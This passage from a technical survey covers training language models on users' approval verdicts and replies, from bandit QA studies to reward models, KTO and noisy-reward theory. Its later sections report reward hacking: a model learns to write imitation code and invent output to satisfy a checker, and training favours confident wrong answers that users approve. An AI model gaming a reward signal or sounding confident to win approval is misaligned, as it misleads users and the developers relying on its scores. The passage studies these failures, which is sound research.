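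The table covers online learning, in which the model changes as verdicts arrive. The researchers also tried offline learning, which collects all the verdicts on the starting model's answers and then trains on them repeatedly. Since the model changes during this training, each reward has to be multiplied by π_now(y|x) / π_then(y|x), the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the user saw it. They capped this ratio at 1. Offline learning did better than online on SQuAD, HotpotQA and Natural Questions when the starting model was stronger, but on SearchQA it reduced even the strongest starting model's score from 65.0 to 4.1. It also exposes users to the starting model's mistakes for longer. With 64 starting examples on SQuAD, average regret per question was 1.04 offline and 0.63 online, where each wrong answer counts as 1.1.

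Verdicts can also adapt a system to a new kind of question. The team trained models on all the labels of one dataset and then gave them only verdicts on another. F1 rose by more than 2 points in 22 of the 30 combinations. The model trained on TriviaQA went from an F1 of 0.2 to 73 on HotpotQA. Transfer to SearchQA mostly failed, and the F1 of a model trained on SQuAD fell from 23.5 to 4.2 on that dataset.

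To test the effect of wrong verdicts, the researchers flipped a random 8 or 20 percent of them. Where learning had worked with clean verdicts, flipping 8 percent made little difference to the final result. At 20 percent, some of the weakest models failed to learn, including the SQuAD model with 64 starting examples. Even then, the simulated users were much better judges than many real ones. A 20 percent flip rate puts t at 0.80 and f at 0.20, a difference of 0.60, whereas the ratings that Steyvers and colleagues collected implied a difference of at most about 0.18. Random flips are also milder than real users' errors, which tend to favour particular kinds of wrong answer.

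### Verdicts from real people

The same three researchers and Hung-Ting Chen then replaced the simulation with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*). Before seeing any passage, each worker chose a Wikipedia topic and one aspect of it, then asked a question they didn't know the answer to. The system highlighted its answer in a Wikipedia paragraph or stated that the paragraph didn't contain one. The worker then pressed "correct", "partially correct" or "wrong". For example, a worker who asked when Wrigley Field was built saw "April 23, 1914" highlighted in a paragraph about the stadium's history.

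The system decided whether the paragraph contained an answer to the question and, if so, which span to select. The researchers turned each verdict into a separate reward for each decision.

| The system's decision | "Correct" | "Partially correct" | "Wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question is unanswerable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The question is answerable | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| This span is the answer | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

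The zero in the last column reflects the bandit problem. When a user rejects a span, the developer can't tell whether the system picked the wrong words or should have declared the question unanswerable, so the decision about whether the question is answerable receives no update. The penalty is −1 because models in pilot studies declared too many questions unanswerable.

The researchers first trained the model on 512 labelled examples. They then ran nine rounds of about 200 interactions each, updating the model after every round on the new verdicts mixed with older ones. Over 1,831 interactions, the share of "correct" verdicts rose from 47.7 to 69.4 percent. To measure whether answers were actually correct, the researchers had randomly asked some workers to find the answer to their own question instead of judging the system's. They added two more annotations per question to create a test set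 of 869 examples. F1 on this set also rose, from 39.2 to 66.6.

Most of the improvement came from learning when not to answer. F1 on unanswerable questions rose from 12.5 to 74.1, mostly in the first round, while F1 on answerable questions rose from 55.4 to 62. Since 35 to 40 percent of the questions were unanswerable, they account for roughly 85 percent of the total gain. Users could see the paragraph, so they could tell when the system was right to decline and reward it.

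Gao and colleagues also checked whether the users, rather than the model, had changed, for example by asking easier questions. In the ninth round they brought back the original model and assigned some interactions to it at random. This time 47.9 percent of its verdicts were "correct", almost exactly its original score.

Collecting verdicts over several rounds worked better than collecting them all at once. A model that learned from about 800 verdicts on the starting model's answers reached an F1 of 56.6, while one that received a similar number over four rounds reached 64.3. An updated model makes new mistakes, which users can judge only after it makes them. In a separate comparison, the best starting point was a model trained on all of NewsQA, a large dataset of news questions that contained no unanswerable ones.

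In a sample of 100 verdicts from the first round, the researchers found that 18 percent were noisy, although the workers had passed a test and could read the passage. The training also depended on 402 questions with known answers, which the team used in each round to choose the training settings and the version of the model to keep.

Li, Sharma and colleagues (2022) reported a smaller gain for a system that found whole passages to answer questions about Covid-19. In *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering*, they collected about 9,400 ratings with written explanations from paid workers, trained a second model to predict the ratings, and used its score to reorder the system's top five passages. The share of questions with the correct passage in first place rose from 64.8 to 66.6 percent. A similar model trained on the system's original data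 reached 66.0 percent, and combining both kinds of data gave 68.0 percent.

### Why a visible source passage matters

These experiments show that yes-or-no verdicts can raise accuracy, but the systems were small and the users' task was unusually easy, because they could compare the highlighted words with the paragraph around them. Someone who asks a chatbot for a dissertation title usually sees no such paragraph. Correctness was also defined by the paragraph, so a user could properly approve an answer it supported even if the paragraph itself was mistaken.

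An extractive system also has few ways to win approval without being right. It can change which words it selects from the passage, but unlike a language model, it can't write a longer explanation, use a more confident tone or invent a citation.

### Fitting a reward model to approval

With current language models, a developer can put a reward model between the verdicts and the update. For each question x and answer y, the reward model produces a score s(x, y), and the logistic function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) converts it into a probability of approval. Let v be 1 if the user approved the answer and 0 if not. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy:

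loss = −[v · log σ(s) + (1 − v) · log(1 − σ(s))].

If the reward model predicts a 0.9 probability of approval, the loss is 0.11 when the user approves the answer and 2.30 when the user rejects it. Over many verdicts, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual approval rates. Han and colleagues fitted Meta's model of heart reactions this way. In the earlier example, where users approved 81 of 100 answers although only 70 were correct, a reward model that could not distinguish between the answers would give each one an approval probability of 0.81.

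The developer then trains the language model to maximise

average of s(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the penalty's strength. During this training, the reward model scores new answers that no user has judged, so its scores are extrapolations.

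*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a social chatbot built on Meta's Llama 3.1, reports a case where the extrapolation failed. In tests on user conversations, a reward model scored the twelfth version's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, but a measure of engagement fell by 2.9 percent when real users tried the new version. The team now treats a rate above 65 percent as a warning sign. Reward models also went out of date. One trained on data up to September 2024 matched 60.8 percent of annotators' preferences in that month's batch of live chats, but only 50 to 51 percent in three later batches, about the level of guessing. These reward models predicted which responses people found engaging, but one that predicts "correct" clicks faces the same risk when the language model or its users change.

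### Training directly on good-or-bad labels

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. Each training example needs only one answer and a label of good or bad. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), an earlier method that also trains the model directly, needs pairs of answers to the same question, with one preferred to the other. KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

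For each labelled answer, the method calculates how much more likely the answer has become since training began:

r(x, y) = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

It compares r with a reference point z₀, an estimate of the KL divergence between the current and the original model. The value of the answer is then

λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) if the label is good, and λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the label is bad.

The loss is λ_D or λ_U minus this value, averaged over the data, so training pushes good answers above the reference point z₀ and bad ones below it. The reference point discourages crude solutions because, if the model moves far from the original merely to make good answers more likely, z₀ rises too and the value doesn't improve.

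The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for an unequal number of good and bad labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that the total weight of the good labels is between 1 and 1.5 times that of the bad ones. For a log with 81 approvals and 19 rejections, each rejection would count about three to four times as much as an approval.

The S-shape of σ also limits the influence of surprising labels. An update is strongest when r is close to z₀ and weakens as the two move apart. When β(r − z₀) is −4, a "good" label has about one-fourteenth of its maximum influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this protects somewhat against mislabelled answers, but may also cause training to ignore correct answers that are hard to learn. The protection is weak at first because r starts at zero for every answer, so a mistaken approval initially counts as much as an accurate one.

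In their tests, KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. One model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 39.0 before this training, 40.0 after DPO and 53.5 after KTO. It was still 50.0 when KTO used only one answer per question, as it would with users' verdicts. On MMLU, which depends more on factual knowledge, the score was 57.2 before, 58.2 after DPO and 58.6 after KTO. The labels came from existing preference data, with the preferred answer counted as good and the other as bad. The results therefore show that single labels can replace pairs, but not that users' verdicts would be accurate enough. *MR-Align* (2025) bases a method intended to make reasoning models more factual on KTO.

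In real data, thumbs-up and thumbs-down can also come from different kinds of request. If a chatbot writes well but programs badly, most of the thumbs-up come from writing requests and most of the thumbs-down from programming ones. Training then contrasts the two kinds of request more than it contrasts good and bad answers. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to correct this. A small classifier is trained to estimate the probability of a thumbs-up from the request alone. The weight of each thumbs-down is then multiplied by that probability divided by the probability of a thumbs-down. A rejection on a topic where users approve 80 percent of answers has a weight of 4, and one on a topic where they approve 20 percent has a weight of 0.25. This makes the two sets of requests comparable, but the model learns least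 from rejections on the topics where users reject its answers most often.

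## Inferring verdicts from what users say next

Users click a feedback button after few answers, but they reply to many, and the reply often contains a verdict on the answer. For example, a user who knows the year of Kalai's dissertation might respond to a wrong date with "no, that's wrong" or "it was 2001". Developers can use a language model to turn these replies into labels. This yields far more data than buttons do, but the model can misread a reply, which adds to the errors users make in judging answers.

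### From a reply to a label

The pipeline has four steps:

1. Find the messages in which a user reacts to the model's previous answer.
2. Classify each reaction, for instance as a correction or as praise.
3. Attach the label to the answer the user was reacting to.
4. Train on the labelled answers.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sort users' reactions into five categories: repeating or rephrasing the request, saying the answer is wrong and explaining why, saying it is wrong without explaining, asking for clarification, and praising or thanking the model. Only praise and thanks count as positive. The researchers gave each conversation to Mixtral, an openly available language model, and asked it to quote the words that contained a reaction. A script then discarded any quotation that didn't appear in the user's messages.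 They obtained 173,859 labels from 334,319 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of public conversations with 25 language models. Negative labels outnumbered positive ones by about 15 to 1, which is unsurprising, since users gain little by thanking the model but may get a better answer by correcting it.

Many of the labels were wrong. One of the researchers had found 101 reactions by reading a sample of the conversations. Mixtral marked 134 passages in the same sample, and 58 of them matched the researcher's. Averaged over resamples of the data, its precision (the share of its findings that were right) was 0.43 and its recall (the share of the 101 reactions that it found) was 0.58. It put only 38 reactions in the right category, although it never confused praise with a complaint. Some of its mistakes were debatable. One user asked a chatbot how it worked and then asked, "Can I make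 you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this as a request for clarification, and the researcher labelled it as a new question.

People also disagree about what counts as a reaction. A second annotator agreed with the first at a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to look for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. GPT-4o's kappa with human experts was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to the agreement between the experts. Liu and colleagues tested the smaller GPT-4o-mini on every message in 108 conversations, and its precision was 0.61 and its recall 0.36. Recall was 0.69 when they gave it only short extracts known to end in a reaction, so much of the difficulty is in finding the reactions in a long conversation.

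### How often users react

Estimates of how often users react vary widely. Most are based on WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, and it labelled 82 percent neutral. The table compares their estimate with four others.

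| | What they counted | Share with a reaction | Positive reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 223 LMSYS conversations | 35% | 9 of 101 reactions |
| Shi and colleagues | 148,715 WildChat conversations | 12.8% | 3.7% of conversations |
| Jin and colleagues | WildChat user messages | 27.8% | 1.25% of messages |
| Peng and colleagues | 10,000 WildChat follow-ups | 18% | 1% of follow-ups |
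| Liu and colleagues | Second messages in 34 WildChat conversations | 88% | Rare |

Different definitions must explain much of this range, since four of the five rows describe the same collection. Liu and colleagues counted any rephrasing or request for missing detail, whereas Peng and colleagues used a classifier that labelled messages "neutral" unless the user expressed a clear opinion. Praise is scarce in all the studies, but at about 1 percent of messages it is still roughly ten times as common as hearts were on Meta's chatbot.

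Many reactions have little to do with correctness. Of the 101 reactions that Don-Yehiya and colleagues identified by hand, 31 told the model it was wrong. Another 61 repeated the request or asked for clarification, which may only mean that the answer was incomplete or the user had worded the question badly.

Replies also don't reveal errors that users can't see, and people sometimes thank a chatbot out of politeness even after it has failed them. Many users stay silent, which affects any average a developer calculates from the rest.

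### Rewriting the answers that users criticised

A complaint often indicates what a better answer would look like, which a thumbs-down can't do. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise what each dissatisfied user wanted and then write a new answer with that summary as its instructions. They paired the new answers with the originals to make 20,281 preference pairs for DPO.

Phi 3, a small model from Microsoft, scored 15.4 percent on Arena-Hard before this training and 32.4 percent afterwards. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult requests, and a language model compares each answer with a baseline model's. But a control version of Phi 3 reached 30.5 percent without any data from users. It learned from GPT-4o's answers to different prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better of two answers each time. So most of the gain probably came from imitating GPT-4o.

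Jin and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). The model reads the user's reply, rewrites its own answer, and learns through DPO to prefer the rewrite. For requests that drew no reaction, a reward model picks the best and worst of 64 answers, using a summary of the user's earlier conversations. On standard tests of open-ended requests, Jin and colleagues report a gain of 17.7 points when a reward model had removed the poor rewrites and 3.3 points when it had not. Training on such rewrites therefore relies heavily on the reward model as well as the users.

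To test reasoning, they took 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems, in which people had already marked the mistakes. A simulated user then wrote comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", without giving the correct answer. Training on the rewrites raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the score rose from 44.9 to 50.1 percent, although the training contained only mathematics. These benchmarks have known answers, so the gains are evidence of improved correctness. However, the complaints were as accurate as the human markings behind them. The only comparison was with the starting model, so some of the gain may have come from extra practice at mathematics.

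### A satisfaction scale as a reward

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on users' replies. A language model sorted each reply in WildChat into one of five levels of satisfaction. The replies in the table are invented examples for the dissertation question.

| Level | A reply that might fit | Score in training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "That's useless." | 1 |
| Error correction | "No, it was 2001." | 2 |
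| Neutral ambiguity | "Now write me a poem." | Not used |
| Positive engagement | "Who supervised it?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Perfect, thank you." | 4 |

Counting engagement as approval gives the developer many more positive labels, but those labels are less closely tied to correctness. A user who believes a wrong dissertation title may well ask who supervised the dissertation, and the wrong title then scores 3. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat a request for clarification as negative, so the same follow-up question could get opposite labels in the two datasets.

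The reward model learns through ordinal regression, which uses the order of the levels. If L is the level of a reply, the model estimates three probabilities: that L is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Training minimises

loss = −Σ [I(L > k) · log P(L > k) + (1 − I(L > k)) · log(1 − P(L > k))], summed over k = 1, 2 and 3.

Here I(L > k) is 1 if the actual level is above k and 0 if not. Each term is the same cross-entropy loss that a developer would use for a yes-or-no verdict. The final reward is the expected level:

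R = 1 + P(L > 1) + P(L > 2) + P(L > 3).

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. If the user corrected an error (level 2), the loss is 1.13, of which 0.92 comes from the middle estimate being too high. Training uses only the order of the levels, but the reward treats the steps between them as equal.

Users often object when a chatbot rightly refuses an improper request, so Peng and colleagues used a language model to find and correct the misleading labels that result. This changed only 572 of about 186,000 labels, but it raised the share of test cases in which the smaller of their two reward models preferred a proper refusal from 28.5 to 90.4 percent. However, it also made the model less likely to prefer a helpful answer to a refusal on harmless requests, from 97.0 percent of the time to 72.0 percent.

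The larger reward model scored 65.6 percent on a test of picking correct answers, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 64.4. Part of that small lead may come from its base model, Qwen3, which is newer than theirs. Peng and colleagues then used the larger reward model to train Llama 3.1. For each of 20,000 prompts, Llama wrote eight answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair for DPO. The table compares the results with those of the same training using ArmoRM, a conventional reward model.

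| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.6 | 49.6 | 48.0 | 55.7 |
| Reward from users' replies | 87.9 | 51.6 | 48.9 | 63.5 |
| Reward from ArmoRM | 86.7 | 49.4 | 50.3 | 57.7 |

The largest gain was on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges open-ended answers. Gains in mathematics (GSM8K and MATH-500) were smaller. On MMLU-Pro, which depends most on knowledge, the reward from users' replies added less than one point and did worse than ArmoRM.

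### Scoring the original answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening and colleagues train on users' replies through a form of self-distillation in which the model learns from the predictions it makes when it also has the user's reply as input. The method uses no classifier, rewritten answer or separate reward model.

Let x be the conversation up to and including the question, y the model's answer, and o the user's next message. The model scores y twice, once as usual and once with o added to the prompt as a "future user message" that should guide the answer. For each token y_i (a word or piece of a word), the training signal is

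A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, c_i) / π(y_i | x, c_i)],

where c_i is the part of the answer before that token. If the reply makes the token more likely, A_i is positive, and if it makes the token less likely, A_i is negative. The update is then

θ ← θ + η · Σ A_i · ∇ log π(y_i | x, c_i), summed over the tokens of the answer.

This is the basic update for yes-or-no verdicts, except that every token has its own reward. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they asked for YES or NO only. Adding that objection to the prompt makes the extra words much less likely, so the update discourages them.

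The same mechanism can separate the right and wrong parts of a factual answer. Suppose an answer names the right university but dates the dissertation to 2002, and the user replies that it was 2001. If the probability of "2002" is 0.5 without the reply and 0.05 with it, the training signal for "2002" is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. The probability of the university's name barely changes, so its signal is close to zero, whereas a thumbs-down would have penalised both the name and the date.

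But A_i only measures how far the reply shifts the model's probabilities. If the model correctly says 2001 and a mistaken user insists on 2002, the update discourages the correct year to the extent that the reply lowers the model's probability for it. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish benign from adversarial replies. They also prove that, under idealised assumptions, it maximises a hidden reward specific to the user who replied. For a factual question, that reward may depend on what the user believes.

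The researchers trained four models on about 50,000 replies from 14,000 conversations in the dataset that Shi and colleagues filtered for reactions. Older versions of ChatGPT wrote the answers. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge open-ended answers. The Arena-Hard column covers that benchmark's mathematics and coding requests.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
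| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, before preference training | 34.3 → 35.2 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after preference training | 50.4 → 51.8 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Self-distillation mainly improved how the models handled open-ended requests. Their MMLU-Pro scores changed by between −0.1 and +0.8 points. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers instead lowered its score from 58.1 to 51.2, so the users' replies must have supplied something that the answers alone did not.

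The method also handled unfiltered conversations. When a user asks for an email and then for 27 times 4, the second message hardly changes the probability of the email, so the update is close to zero. After training on a random sample from WildChat, Qwen3-8B still improved to 50.7 on AlpacaEval, but its Arena-Hard score fell from 14.0 to 13.4 and its MMLU-Pro score was almost unchanged at 62.4.

RLHI takes more steps than self-distillation, since the developer must generate new answers and filter out the bad ones. But the new answers can contain facts or arguments that the originals lacked, whereas self-distillation, as tested here, only rescored the words already in the log. The published gains don't show which method is better, because the two teams used different starting models and different data.

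### The dispute over how much replies teach

Liu and colleagues doubt that the content of complaints adds much. They took 1,000 exchanges each from the LMSYS and WildChat collections in which a user had complained about an answer. GPT-4o-mini then answered each original request twice, once from the request alone and once after also reading the first answer and the complaint. A reward model compared the two new answers. On the LMSYS exchanges, it preferred the one informed by the complaint only 19 percent of the time. When the reward model could also read the complaint, the figure rose to 48 percent, still less than half.

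They also fine-tuned two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new answers of each kind. The table gives the results for WildChat, including a control in which GPT-4o-mini answered randomly chosen requests. MT-Bench contains 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench contains longer requests from real users. GPT-4 rated the answers to both.

| Answers used for training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
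|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Requests that led to complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench but, of the three kinds of training, the worst on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. Both benchmarks rate overall quality, so we can't tell from the scores whether the complaints made answers more or less correct.

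Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that complaints are useful and that model judges fail to notice. For their experiment, they planted errors in answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult prompts, mostly in mathematics and programming. They damaged each answer in four ways: reversing cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, swapping a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. People checked 64 of the damaged answers and confirmed that 92 percent were invalid.

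Complaints that explained the fix helped the two repairing models most, but a bare "that's wrong" also helped. In a smaller test, the weaker model repaired 49.2 percent of the errors without a complaint, 59.5 percent when told only that the answer was wrong, and 80.8 percent when the complaint explained the fix. The bare message therefore gave it about a third of the benefit of a full correction. For the stronger model, the bare message raised the repair rate from 86.3 to 89.7 percent.

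Model judges often missed these repairs. When a judge compared the stronger model's revisions, it preferred those made without the complaint 37.8 percent of the time and those made with it 27.2 percent, and rated the rest as ties. Revisions made without the complaint changed the style more, which the judge tended to favour. The judge also did worse on errors that a similar model could not repair unaided. Missed repairs could explain part of Liu and colleagues' result, but their reward model still scored revisions made with the complaint no higher when the complaint was included in its input.

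The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The weaker model dealt with the complaint in 53 percent of cases when it could read the complaint and 26 percent when it couldn't. For the stronger model, the figures were 89 and 70 percent. In some cases, only the revision made with the complaint dealt with it. The judge chose that revision in 54 percent of these cases for the weaker model and 34 percent for the stronger model.

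The evidence from real conversations is much weaker than the evidence from planted errors. A language model judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its agreement with a human annotator (kappa) was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real complaints. A revision that obeys a mistaken user would also pass, so passing does not show that the answer is correct. The planted errors show that an accurate complaint helps a model correct a wrong answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they did not train a model on the complaints.

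## What random and systematic errors in verdicts do to training

All these training methods reward answers that users seem to approve, and users approve many wrong ones. If such errors are equally likely for all kinds of answer, training usually still makes the model more accurate, but more slowly. If they favour a particular kind of answer, such as a confident one, training can make the model less accurate.

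### Expected approval

Suppose an answer is correct with probability p. Users approve it with probability t if it is correct and f if it is wrong, so

expected approval = t · p + f · (1 − p) = f + (t − f)p.

If users approve correct answers at a rate of t = 0.9 and wrong ones at a rate of f = 0.6, the expected approval is 0.81 for an answer that is 70 percent likely to be right and 0.84 for one that is 80 percent likely. As long as t and f are the same for every answer and t exceeds f, ranking answers by expected approval gives the same order as ranking them by how likely they are to be correct, even when users approve most wrong answers.

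The high f does no harm here because it adds the same amount to every answer. Many developers train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Subtracting the average removes f and leaves the differences in correctness, multiplied by t − f, which statisticians call Youden's J.

### When errors only slow learning

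A small t − f makes correct answers harder to pick out. With perfect verdicts, the two answers above would differ by 0.10 in expected approval, but when t − f is 0.3, they differ by only 0.03. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of verdicts, so detecting the smaller difference takes about 11 times as many verdicts (1/0.3²) as perfect verdicts would. If t − f is 0.18, the largest gap consistent with the ratings collected by Steyvers and colleagues, the factor is about 31. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) proved an upper bound that also grows as 1/(t − f)², for a method that learns the value of each possible action.

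Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO changes w, the probability that the model answers a question wrongly:

rate of change of w = −η · [(t − f) / σ] · w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If t exceeds f, w falls towards 0. If f exceeds t, w rises towards 1, and if they are equal, w has no tendency to move either way. Learning is slow when w is near 0 or 1. The formula describes the average update and leaves out the sampling error that makes the number of verdicts grow as 1/(t − f)². In this theory, errors affect how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". When they trained a small model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards, accuracy rose if t exceeded f and fell if f exceeded t.

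Most of the evidence on how wrong verdicts affect training comes from experiments in which an automatic checker replaces users, so that researchers can plant errors of a known kind and still measure true correctness. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. In one of those studies, a Qwen model reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark when the researchers flipped the rewards for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent with accurate rewards. But a Llama model in the same study collapsed when they flipped the rewards for 30 percent.

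Other experiments contradict "rate, not fate" more directly. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that two small models did not recover the accuracy they lost to random errors, even when trained with much more computing power. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems. It reached 74.3 percent with accurate rewards, 69.4 percent with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, and 48.4 percent with t = 0.5 and f = 0.4.

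The KL penalty for moving away from the original model explains part of the loss. If users accept a fraction t of correct answers and a fraction f of incorrect ones, errors shrink the average reward for being correct from 1 to t − f, while the penalty stays the same size. The best balance between the two multiplies the original model's odds of a correct answer by e^((t − f)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model starts at 50 percent accuracy and β is 0.5, accurate verdicts raise it to 88 percent, but verdicts with t − f = 0.3 raise it only to 65 percent, however long training continues. El Mansouri and colleagues proved a similar result for GRPO.

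### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows t and f can replace each verdict with a corrected reward:

corrected reward = (V − f) / (t − f),

where V is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. For a correct answer, V averages t, so the corrected reward averages 1. For a wrong answer, V averages f, so the corrected reward averages 0. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.6, an approval is worth about 1.33 and a rejection −2. The rejection counts for more because users at these rates rarely reject a correct answer.

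The formula comes from Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, who studied how to train a classifier when random errors have flipped some of its yes-or-no labels. Let ρ(y) be the probability that a true label y gets flipped, and let ℓ(y) be the loss the classifier would incur if the label were y. They replaced the loss for each observed label with

[(1 − ρ(−y)) · ℓ(y) − ρ(y) · ℓ(−y)] / [1 − ρ(+1) − ρ(−1)],

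and showed that this equals the true loss on average. For verdicts, ρ(+1) is 1 − t and ρ(−1) is f. Setting ℓ to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" then gives the corrected reward. Their method requires t to exceed f.

The correction removes the average error but not the random variation. Because it divides by t − f, the corrected rewards fluctuate more as t and f get closer. Wang and colleagues note that the correction becomes useless when the two are nearly equal. It also cannot change which of two answers ranks higher, because it applies the same linear formula to every verdict. It mainly restores the size of the reward relative to the KL penalty.

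Standard GRPO undoes even that, because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divided by an estimate of the standard deviation that accurate rewards would have. In a test with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a small Qwen model scored 75.7 percent without the correction, 75.4 with the plain correction and 77.9 with the new divisor. With accurate rewards it scored 78.4 percent.

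They also tried real reward models. The largest gain was for a small Llama model, which went from 52.5 to 59.2 percent. They first had to estimate the reward models' error rates, using about 1,500 questions with known answers, a fifth of the training set. A developer who relies on users because true answers are scarce would therefore still have to check a sample.

### When the error rates depend on style

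The ranking can go wrong when t and f differ between kinds of answer. In the table, which uses invented rates, users approve confident answers more often than plain ones, especially when the answers are wrong.

| Style | t | f | Probability of being correct | Expected approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.90 | 0.30 | 70% | 0.72 |
| Confident | 0.95 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.775 |

Training on these verdicts favours the confident answer, even though that answer is less likely to be right. A confident answer has a higher expected reward than this plain one whenever its probability of being correct exceeds about 34 percent. Yet t exceeds f in both styles, so a developer who examined either style alone would see nothing wrong with the verdicts.

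Collecting more verdicts doesn't correct a systematic error. With 100 verdicts on each answer, the plain answer would still come out ahead by luck about one time in five, but with 10,000 on each it almost never would. The extra verdicts would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

A confident style also raises approval more when the model is wrong (from 0.30 to 0.60) than when it is right (from 0.90 to 0.95), so the reward for sounding confident is largest where it does the most harm.

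If the correction uses one pair of rates for all answers, the confident answer still scores higher than the plain one. Using each style's own rates gives 0.7 for the plain answer and 0.5 for the confident one, their true probabilities of being correct. But the developer would have to measure t and f for every style that affects users' judgement, and training can produce styles that nobody has measured.

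*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested errors of this kind by adding them to a checker for arithmetic problems. With an accurate checker, the two main models improved from about 20 to 90 percent correct. Random errors only delayed the improvement, and so did rejecting correct answers because of their format. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

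Approving wrong answers did lasting damage. In one version, the checker accepted answers that were only close to the right number. By about step 50 it was approving nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and accuracy stalled. In two others, the checker accepted any answer containing a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 64.3 percent when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6 percent when it was "python", compared with 85.6 percent for an accurate checker. A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but to use the word "python", the model learned to write imitation code and invent the output.

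The checker's error rate before training didn't predict how much damage it would do. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right number, it approved fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up less accurate. Training for longer didn't reliably repair the damage. Using an accurate checker at every tenth step largely prevented the stalls, but it had to be used at every second step to prevent the collapse.

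A systematic error does this much harm only if the model can learn to trigger it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) distinguishes random flips from the errors of a real set of programming tests, which recur on particular tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that such faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but did not affect accuracy on new problems. By contrast, a language model can adopt a confident tone on almost any question.

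### When users share a misconception

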